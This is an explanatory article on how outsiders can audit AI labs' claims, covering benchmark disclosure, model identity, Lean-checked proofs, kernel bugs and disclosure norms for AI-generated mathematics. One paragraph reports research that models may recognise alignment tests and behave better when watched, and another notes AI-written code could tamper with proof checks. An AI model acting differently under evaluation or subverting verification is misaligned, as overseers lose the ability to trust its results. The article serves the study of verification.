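# Auditability of AI lab research: what a verifiable disclosure contains and how it is enforced

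## What makes a lab's claim auditable

Auditability in AI research is the degree to which people outside a lab can test the lab's claims about its own work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announce mathematical theorems, test scores, training results and findings about the safety of their models. Regulators, customers and other researchers act on these announcements, but the companies withhold much of the material that could confirm or refute them, including the models and the logs. How much outsiders can test depends on what a lab chooses, or is legally required, to release.

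*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. FrontierMath is a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring) made up of research-level mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. To test this claim, sceptics would need the problems and their answers, or the help of someone who holds them. They would need to know how many attempts the model had at each problem, how long it could work, which tools it could use, and who marked the answers. They would also need to query the model that OpenAI tested, which may differ from the one it now sells. And they would want to know whether OpenAI ran the test once or published the best of many runs.

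These demands are meant to establish whether the claim is true, whether the released material is about the system the lab named, and whether the record is complete, including failures. We call these truth, identity and completeness. A lab can do well on one and badly on the others.

### Truth, identity and completeness

A claim can be true even when the evidence offered for it is weak. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines 17 published claims that a compressed model, one shrunk so that it needs less computing power, performs as well as the original. It checks whether each test was large enough to detect the difference that the developers called negligible. On a test of 100 questions, for example, chance moves a 90% score by about three points, so the test can't rule out a two-point loss. According to the paper, several of the 17 claims are very probably correct, but that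 does not mean their tests were large enough to show it.

To audit a safety claim, an outsider must be able to confirm which model it describes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to models through an API, the interface by which other programs query a model. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, but none published anything that would let an outsider confirm that the model now answering queries is the one in the safety document. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the report a lab publishes with a model, gives safety scores for the product lines "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not state which dated version received the scores. A name can also stay the same while the model changes, as "deepseek-chat" did across ten documented releases over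 nineteen months.

One person did the scoring for that study and a co-author then audited the evidence, so a second rater might change a few of the finer scores. The zero out of nine is more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples to it. They also found that Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployed model with a fingerprint computed from its contents, which suggests that other companies don't do this mostly because of their practices rather than technical limits.

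Completeness is the hardest of the three to judge from outside, since a missing record seldom leaves a trace. Labs can select results without being dishonest. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports some dangerous-capability results as the maximum over several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. That choice is cautious, and Anthropic discloses it. A lab that reported the best of twenty runs on a mathematics benchmark without saying so would be making the same kind of selection in its own favour. For scientific discoveries credited to AI, *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) therefore calls for the full log of prompts and responses, so that readers can see how much people steered the model or picked among its answers. It also calls for the training code, the training data and the model itself to be made public, which is among the most demanding positions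 on how much labs should publish.

Lost records can sink a claim even when nobody hid anything. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) went back over a test of models that interpret medical images and gave each headline claim one of four verdicts:

- retained, if the surviving files established it directly;
- restricted, if the calculation held only for the archived, automatically generated labels;
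- unverifiable, if the project had not kept a necessary identity, configuration or source;
- withdrawn, if the experiment that was run did not measure the contrast that was reported.

Statistical significance did not affect the verdict. A claim with a very small p-value could still be withdrawn because the p-value came from a different comparison than the one claimed.

### Claims, artifacts, auditors and disclosures

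A claim here is a specific statement by a lab about a result, a model or its own conduct that could be true or false. The 98% figure is one. In the same announcement, OpenAI describes Astra as the world's most intelligent model and the one most in line with human intent, and it is hard to think of an observation that would refute that. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford HAI guide for policymakers, distinguishes a criterion, which people can measure directly (such as accuracy in arithmetic), from a construct, which they cannot (such as intelligence). A score is evidence about a criterion. Using it to support a claim about a construct takes a further argument, which outsiders also need to see.

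An artifact is anything the research produces that bears on a claim: a proof file, code, a dataset, the record of a test, or the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that, with the code, make up the model). An auditor is a person or body outside the lab that tests its claims. Some auditors work only from public material, while others get confidential access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include access to non-public information in their definition of frontier AI auditing. A verifiable disclosure is a release that lets a competent outsider test a claim without having to trust the lab that made it. If only a confidential auditor sees the evidence, everyone else has to trust the auditor instead, though that may still be a good arrangement.

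*Don't Trust the Process* argues that more verifiability can undermine accountability. The concern has some merit even when labs are honest, because a successful check supports only the claim it covers, and a lab's choice of which claims to make checkable determines where outsiders will look.

The idea is older than the current generation of models. In the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers complained that they often could not reproduce one another's published results. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, adopted a checklist on code and data in 2019, and by 2020 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had badges for artifacts that were available, reviewed or validated (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage,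 Avin and colleagues, 2020) extended the discussion from papers to companies. It defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be judged from evidence and arguments. The report grew out of a workshop held in San Francisco a year earlier, and it made ten recommendations on institutions, software and hardware, including outside audits, bounties for finding flaws, and secure chips. It borrowed from nuclear and aviation safety the practice of setting out a claim, the evidence, and the argument that connects them. Brundage and colleagues complained that developers' claims were often too vague to assess, and conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all. OpenAI, where several of them worked, said at the time that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

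### Three ways to check, and what they cost

Outsiders can check a lab's result by recomputing it from the lab's published files or, more thoroughly, by running the method again themselves. *Logical AI OS* (2026), a preprint about a system that makes language models follow instructions more reliably, allows only the first kind of check. It publishes the prompts, the models' answers, the verdict on each answer and the program that produced the verdicts, so anyone can recompute the verdicts. Outsiders cannot generate new answers or try the method on new data, and the paper describes the work as recomputable but not independently re-runnable. Recomputing catches arithmetic errors and altered tables, but it does not catch a badly designed test because it repeats the same design.

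In an independent repetition, an outsider writes new test questions, or trains a new model by the published method, and checks whether the result holds. This can expose errors built into the lab's own materials, but it takes more work, and the lab can dispute a failed repetition by saying that the outsider did something differently.

Checking a certificate avoids most of this labour. A certificate is an object that anyone can verify without redoing the search that found it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 times 97 equals 8,051 takes one line. The most important certificates in AI research are proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel checks the proof, often within minutes, and the same kernel would check a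 textbook exercise or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement in the file is the theorem that the lab announced.

Claims about training are at the other end of the scale. If a lab says that a new method halved the cost of training its largest model, the direct check is to train the model twice, with and without the method. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A single chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform that many, and few outsiders have the thousands of chips needed to finish in weeks. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked governments to fund computing power for academics so that they could verify industry's claims.

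Benchmark scores are often reported without the details needed to check them, although checking them should be comparatively easy. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and looked for basic settings, such as the prompt template and the limit on answer length. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Independent repetition is also rare, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Some of the missing settings may exist in papers or code that the collection did not capture, which would lower the 96.5% figure but would not explain the disagreements.

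Money and computing power may not be enough to verify a claim of low risk, because no agreed test exists for some of what it asserts. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Position* that behavioural tests cannot verify the absence of hidden objectives, since the tester sees only outputs. Those outputs may also mislead, because a model that recognises a test of alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) might behave better during the test than elsewhere. A perfect rerun would then reproduce a misleading score. In work published in November 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, AI investigators explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that a setting looked fake or that a task was bait.

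Vishwarupe and colleagues call the overall pattern an evidential inversion, meaning that the more depends on a claim, the less outsiders can reproduce it. They rate ordinary machine-learning results well because researchers release code, weights and a fixed test set, and they rate conclusions about systemic risk poorly because these come with almost no traceable method. For example, when a lab reports that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons above the lab's threshold, a reader would need the test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it to check the claim. Labs almost never publish the protocol or the reasons. These ratings are the judgement of authors who are arguing for a rule, so counting actual claims is a better way to find out how serious the problem is.

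### How many claims pass

In *From Claim to Check*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public artifacts by 12 model creators to see whether an outsider could validate each one using only the information released with it. Chaudhury scored the claims on a custom six-field rubric designed to measure reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and lack of access to the relevant context of the evaluation. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to address these failures.

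A claim could fail the audit even if a confidential auditor had confirmed it in full, because the public release also had to include the means to repeat the check. The 79% of claims that failed are therefore not necessarily false or impossible to check. The 21% pass rate is also imprecise. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample of everything labs publish, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%, and the range is wider still because claims from the same document tend to share the same faults. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and a stricter or looser rubric would have changed the result.

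An audit's result also depends on which documents the auditor checks. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), another small audit, found that for two of its twelve benchmarks, the README in the code repository contained more of the relevant detail than the benchmark's paper. A single auditor scored everything in one pass, and the audit estimates that a representative study would need fifty to a hundred papers and a second scorer.

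Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger audit, gives a somewhat better picture of disclosure, though still a poor one. It rated 412 claims on a three-point scale, using 68 model cards (short descriptions that developers post with their models) from the hosting site Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. It found that 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% had no substantiation. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated, which fits the inversion that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe. The two audits used different documents and scales, so the gap between 21% and 38% is weak evidence of whose disclosures are better. In both audits, well under half of the claims had adequate support.

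Some of the causes that Chaudhury lists are much easier to remove than others. A lab can fix ambiguous wording with little effort, and describing the protocol in full mostly takes time, since whoever ran the test already knows the settings. Lack of access is harder to fix because a lab may have a good reason to withhold its test questions. A benchmark loses its value once the questions leak into training data, and some safety tests contain material that would help an attacker.

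## Mathematical proofs that outsiders can check by computer

AI labs have come closest to full verifiable disclosure with theorems, partly because publishing a proof, unlike publishing benchmark questions, spoils nothing. Formal proofs make this disclosure possible. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do this by hand, but in practice there are far too many steps, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use Lean to check proofs by computer.

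### From a statement to a checked proof

overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean for programmers, starts with a theorem that 2 equals 2:

`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`

The part between the colon and `:=` is the statement. The proof goes after `:=`, where this example has only `sorry`, a placeholder for a step the writer has not yet proved. Replacing `sorry` with `rfl`, the rule that anything equals itself, completes the proof.

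For longer proofs, people and AI systems write tactics, which are commands such as `simp` (simplify) that search for a proof and fill in its details. When Lean compiles the file, it turns the tactics into a proof term, an explicit object that contains every inference, and the kernel checks that term. In Lean, a statement is a type, the kind of label that programming languages use to tell numbers from text, and a proof is a term of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof by checking that the term has the right type. MIT lecture notes on Lean describe everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, as untrusted search. A model can guess freely when it writes tactics, because the kernel rejects the term if the guess was wrong.

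Proofs also rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three of them:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: a proof may pick an element from any collection that is not empty.
- `Quot.sound`: objects that a definition treats as equivalent become equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those introduced in other files. A separate program can export the compiled terms to a plain data file, so people can check the proof with kernels that other programmers wrote in different languages.

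In an editor, Lean shows a blue double tick beside each theorem that the kernel has accepted. According to Lean's language reference, a reader who relies on the tick has to trust that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean and that the people who wrote the imported libraries were honest. Those assumptions are reasonable for a library that experts wrote and reviewed, but much less safe for millions of lines that an AI system wrote and nobody has read.

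### Buzzard's four questions

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out what to check when those assumptions fail. It is a blog post of 12 November by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, and it lists four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially if AI generated it:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people think it is?
2. Does the code compile?
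3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

A person usually needs to read the statement, but a computer can do most of the remaining work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Buzzard recommends a program called `lake comparator` to check that the proof matches its statement and to guard against kernel bugs.

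An outsider can lack the hardware even to compile a proof, and may have to borrow it from the lab under audit. Anthropic had a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines of Lean. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that no verdict was possible until the code compiled. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the check succeeded.

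### The Riemann hypothesis release

The Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of it made with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could referee the proof in the usual way, so its acceptance depended on the machine checks and the formal statement.

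Alpöge took the statement from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, whose contents human experts review. Apart from the comments after the double dashes, Mathlib's definition reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                           -- for every complex number s
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)           -- where the zeta function is zero,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))  -- leaving out -2, -4, -6 and so on,
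    (_ : s ≠ 1),                      -- and leaving out 1,
  s.re = 1 / 2                        -- the real part of s is one half
```

The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are the "trivial" ones, which mathematicians have long understood and the hypothesis leaves out. The definition has `n + 1` because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. It excludes the number 1 in a separate clause because the zeta function has no value there. A function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns zeta an arbitrary value at 1, and the clause keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

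Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled the library on the day of the release. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules (the separate files that make up the library) compiled without errors. The library proves five main theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the analogous statement for all Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and which number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. All five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, which rules out tampering with those files.

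The theorem in Alpöge's library might still have differed from Mathlib's, because a changed definition somewhere in the 17 million lines could have made `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis` refer to something easy to prove. To rule this out, members of the Lean community wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib and contains the five statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. A program then checks that everything the statements depend on is the same in the challenge and in Alpöge's library. One such program, con-leche in its comparison mode, accepted 51,692 declarations from the challenge and matched all five theorems. By the next day, the `comparator` tool, written independently by other programmers, had confirmed the match.

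Lean users had discussed a simpler version of this in December 2025. Rute (2025) described a proposal to put every open problem in its own small file, so that anyone could paste a claimed solution into an online editor and see whether its author had changed the statement or added axioms. Rute worried that this would only help with cranks who submit one-file proofs. A serious release would be a whole project, as Alpöge's was, so the comparison now runs on exported files and handles any number of modules.

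Sutherland posted both exports for download with their SHA-256 hashes, short codes computed from the files that let anyone confirm they are checking the same bytes. The proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes when unpacked, and the challenge about 0.35. The challenge's hash matched one that a separate public repository had produced automatically.

#### Why the checkers read an export

A Lean library can contain programs that run when it is compiled. Buzzard put Anthropic's Fermat code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. Such code could also tamper with the proof check. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, points out in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that someone submitting a malicious proof can write false compiled files directly or change the computer's memory.

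An exported proof is a list of definitions, statements and proof terms, which the checker reads in a separate process without running any of the library's code. Malicious code might still tamper with the export as Lean writes it, but the altered file would pass only if it contained a valid proof of the matched statement, in which case the theorem would be true anyway.

Several kernels checked the Riemann proof, some from the export and some from the compiled modules. These were the results at 22:05 UTC on the day of release:

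| Checker | What it read | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| leanchecker (Lean's official kernel) | compiled modules | accepted all 175,187 | finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda (independent, written in Rust) | full export | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche (itself proved correct) | full export | accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | compiled modules | accepted all 175,187 | finished about 21:55 UTC |
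| Lean's official kernel | full export | still running | single-threaded |

Some of these runs needed a second try. Five modules hit lean4lean's default step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it. The version of con-leche bundled with Lean declined the proof because it did not support one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland used a newer version. If the checker had found an error, it would have rejected the proof instead.

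Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a sceptic could object that Claude had helped to check its own proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered this objection the following afternoon in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They report that dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file, and that the official kernel had now accepted the export too. They certify that the proof is correct and meets all four of Buzzard's criteria.

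Sutherland estimates that rechecking the proof with con-leche takes about 50 gigabytes of memory and under four minutes on 64 threads, which many university departments could manage.

### When the formal statement is not the famous problem

Mistakes in a formal statement can be hard to see. The Xena post gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The statement looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake that makes a statement false does little damage, since nobody can prove the statement and the error soon comes to light. Errors that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, because the proof compiles and nothing looks wrong.

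Some of these are deliberate. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have solved a famous problem, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Lean also allows a file to redefine the natural numbers, so that a theorem only appears to be Fermat's. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tried such tricks in seven tiny files, all of which compile. Five of them appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the tricks, which altered definitions or types, passed every kernel, and only someone who read the definitions would have caught them.

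The definitions needed for the Riemann hypothesis were easy to read because Mathlib already had them. Many other famous problems need concepts that Mathlib lacks. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and he considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that they are right.

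That argument has some force, because if a definition in the list described the wrong group, the classification would probably be false and therefore impossible to prove. The argument is weaker for a theorem that a wrong definition could make easier to prove. An auditor of such a theorem has to read the definitions, no matter how many kernels have accepted the proof.

### Unfinished steps and extra axioms

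A gap in a proof is usually easy to find if the author has marked it with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. According to an earlier edition of Lean's reference, the editor's basic check catches a `sorry` in the theorem on screen. If the `sorry` is in another file the theorem relies on, `#print axioms` reveals it, because Lean records `sorry` as an axiom.

The same command catches a subtler problem. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that received Lean's blue ticks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the proof exploited a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled machine code returned the whole text. By evaluating the function both ways, the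 company's researchers proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The trick depends on `native_decide`, not on a bug in Lean's kernel. This command makes Lean accept the result of running compiled code and record an extra axiom, so `#print axioms` showed four axioms for the fake Fermat proof instead of the standard three. The flaw affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. It did not compromise that proof, because the audit of the five theorems found only the standard axioms.

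### Kernel bugs and verified checkers

A bug in the kernel is more serious, since every other check depends on the kernel being right. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

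The file exploited the way the kernel handled nested inductive types, which are data types defined partly in terms of other types that contain them. The kernel sometimes dropped part of such a definition without checking that part, so an invalid definition could be accepted and used to prove a false statement. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, the statement that is never true, and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

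The file had also passed nanoda, which outsiders rely on as a second opinion. According to de Moura, two unrelated bugs were involved. Nanoda did check the piece that the official kernel skipped, but a week-old version failed to verify a type name there. The proof used that mistake. The nanoda bug had been public, and fixed, for a week. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel. Several checkers provide less protection than it seems if they share code or their users run old versions.

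Lawrence Paulson, a veteran of the field who works on a rival proof assistant, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them uses a lot of memory, and Paulson compares it to towing a spare car that also turns out not to start. Since the 1970s, some proof assistants have avoided storing proofs by building the rules of logic into a protected part of the program and allowing only that part to create theorems.

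Evidence against Paulson's point came two days later. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes and found several. De Moura reported on 1 August that Nanoda caught all of them. The mistakes turned up in a deliberate search, not in a published false proof, but Nanoda's catching them shows that a second kernel can catch the first one's errors. Stored proofs also matter more to an outside auditor than to someone checking their own work. Without them, the Riemann checks would have had no inert file to use, and everyone who wanted to verify the proof would have had to run Alpöge's code.

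Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and a public collection now has 36. They also wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, took up this problem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes an early attempt that justified each step of each proof separately in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, but was too slow. A later checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

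The proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Roughly, a model assigns a set to every type, and each term becomes a member of its type's set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so there can be no proof of `False` for con-leche to accept. The argument rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz file. It also answers the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent even if it is implemented perfectly.

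The argument still assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of that kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. The argument is also slightly circular, since the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. And con-leche runs as compiled code, so a bug in Lean's compiler could still make its result wrong. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, together with a proof that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now go undetected only if two unrelated compilers had matching bugs. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that both programs accepted the Riemann proof.

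Breitner calls it a theoretical worry that an AI system would sneak a false proof past the kernel on its own initiative, and had seen agents exploit Lean bugs only when asked to. The size of projects may be a more practical problem. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and concedes that the current way of running outside kernels does not scale that far.

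### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, six weeks before the Riemann proof, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems after consulting an advisory group of mathematicians. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it was sharing Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more as it obtained them. According to the repository's description, the manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and some results without Lean versions "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

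OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October, the day after the release. One contained a sign error that broke one of its arguments, and the other two relied on a construction from it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October the company had also repaired 14 other proofs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) consider such corrections normal for mathematics at the frontier. They put the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42% and note that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

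A month later the number of withdrawals was still three, but the Lean coverage looked less complete. Buzzard reported on 12 November that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, however, the code did not state the paper's main result. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression was that it had published before some formalizations were finished. Many files had still not gone through all four tests, although Buzzard knew of no reason to expect them to fail.

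None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal checking keeps errors out, because a single mistake led to all three withdrawals and more than half of the papers in the release had no code. The withdrawals also show how errors can spread through a large release whose papers build on one another. Another manuscript settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. It depends on two other papers in the release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October, so a reader has to check those two as well.

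The best-documented results in OpenAI's release are much easier to assess. One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, though Alpöge's proof has since superseded it. The theorem's Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues point to an outside replication of the check. An outsider can therefore verify some of the release's claims in an afternoon, while others need months of expert reading.

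### What a certificate leaves out

A Lean certificate establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why. Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results of 20 November by how well people could digest them: a readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids, a readable but incomplete one about the related Navier–Stokes equations, and Alpöge's proof, which existed only in Lean. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expected that distilling the ideas in Alpöge's proof would take years. Buzzard was blunter about Anthropic's Fermat proof, telling The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Anthropic's version could hardly have added much, though, because people already understood an earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Any new ideas in the Riemann proof, by contrast, are somewhere in the code.

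A readable proof has its own weaknesses. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the argument with the help of AI models.

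A paper and its accompanying Lean file may contain different arguments. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem can be true and the Lean proof valid even if the written proof contains a mistake. An auditor of the theorem needs only the Lean file, but someone who wants to build on the paper's method has to check the paper too.

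A certificate also contains no evidence of who or what found the proof. Lean's kernel would accept the same term from Claude, Alpöge or a team of number theorists. Alpöge reportedly worked with Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, but an outsider could not confirm either account from the Lean files.

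## Records of how a result was obtained

A lab that announces a theorem usually also makes claims about how it was found, such as that a model proved it without help, cheaply, or on most of its tries. To test whether a model worked alone, an outsider needs every message that people sent it, because help can come late in a conversation or look harmless. For instance, a prompt that asks for a counterexample hints that the conjecture is false. First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved without publishing the solutions, barred people from assisting the models. OpenAI acknowledged that during its attempt, its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful earlier, had asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and had picked the best of a few attempts at some problems. According to The Stack, OpenAI said its model may have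 solved five of the ten, but the researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts. Without such records, outsiders can't work out how much the help contributed.

The number of attempts matters just as much. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, so a lab that reports only the success makes the model look far more reliable than it is.

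The cost of a result also depends on how many attempts failed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and put the cost of each below $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500. If that is right, and the failures cost as much as the successes, the average cost per solution was up to $100,000. The rumour is weak evidence, but OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing the number of problems it tried.

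### The advisory group's recommendations

OpenAI announced on 21 September 2026, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not yet publish the results. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the advisory group (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, and they decided to form an independent group instead. Labs are free to ignore the group's advice. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and that nobody else takes part in their conversations.

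AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September, after the group had asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. It opens with an objection to the whole practice: "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models." The rest is advice for labs that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the usual norms apply: post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. For results that nobody understands yet, the group asks labs to do five things at release:

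1. Search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found them independently, and have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper.
2. Deposit the results promptly in scholarly repositories that no AI lab controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes, and refrain from using them as marketing.
3. Publish, for each result, the model's name, the prompts, a chain of thought (the model's written reasoning, which the lab may summarise), the time taken and the estimated computing cost. The group also encourages labs to release the raw outputs.
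4. Formalize the proofs as far as possible, and where that would take too long, state how far the work has got.
5. Document how AI came to be used on each problem. For a large batch, the lab should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

The group also wants labs to pay for the work of understanding the results, with existing nonprofits deciding who gets the money.

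With items 3 and 5, readers could answer most questions about help, cost and reliability. None of the five items covers the training data. The literature search in item 1 is a partial substitute, since it can find published sources for an idea but not private ones. AGMAI reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the package, which is short of a consensus.

### What OpenAI released a week later

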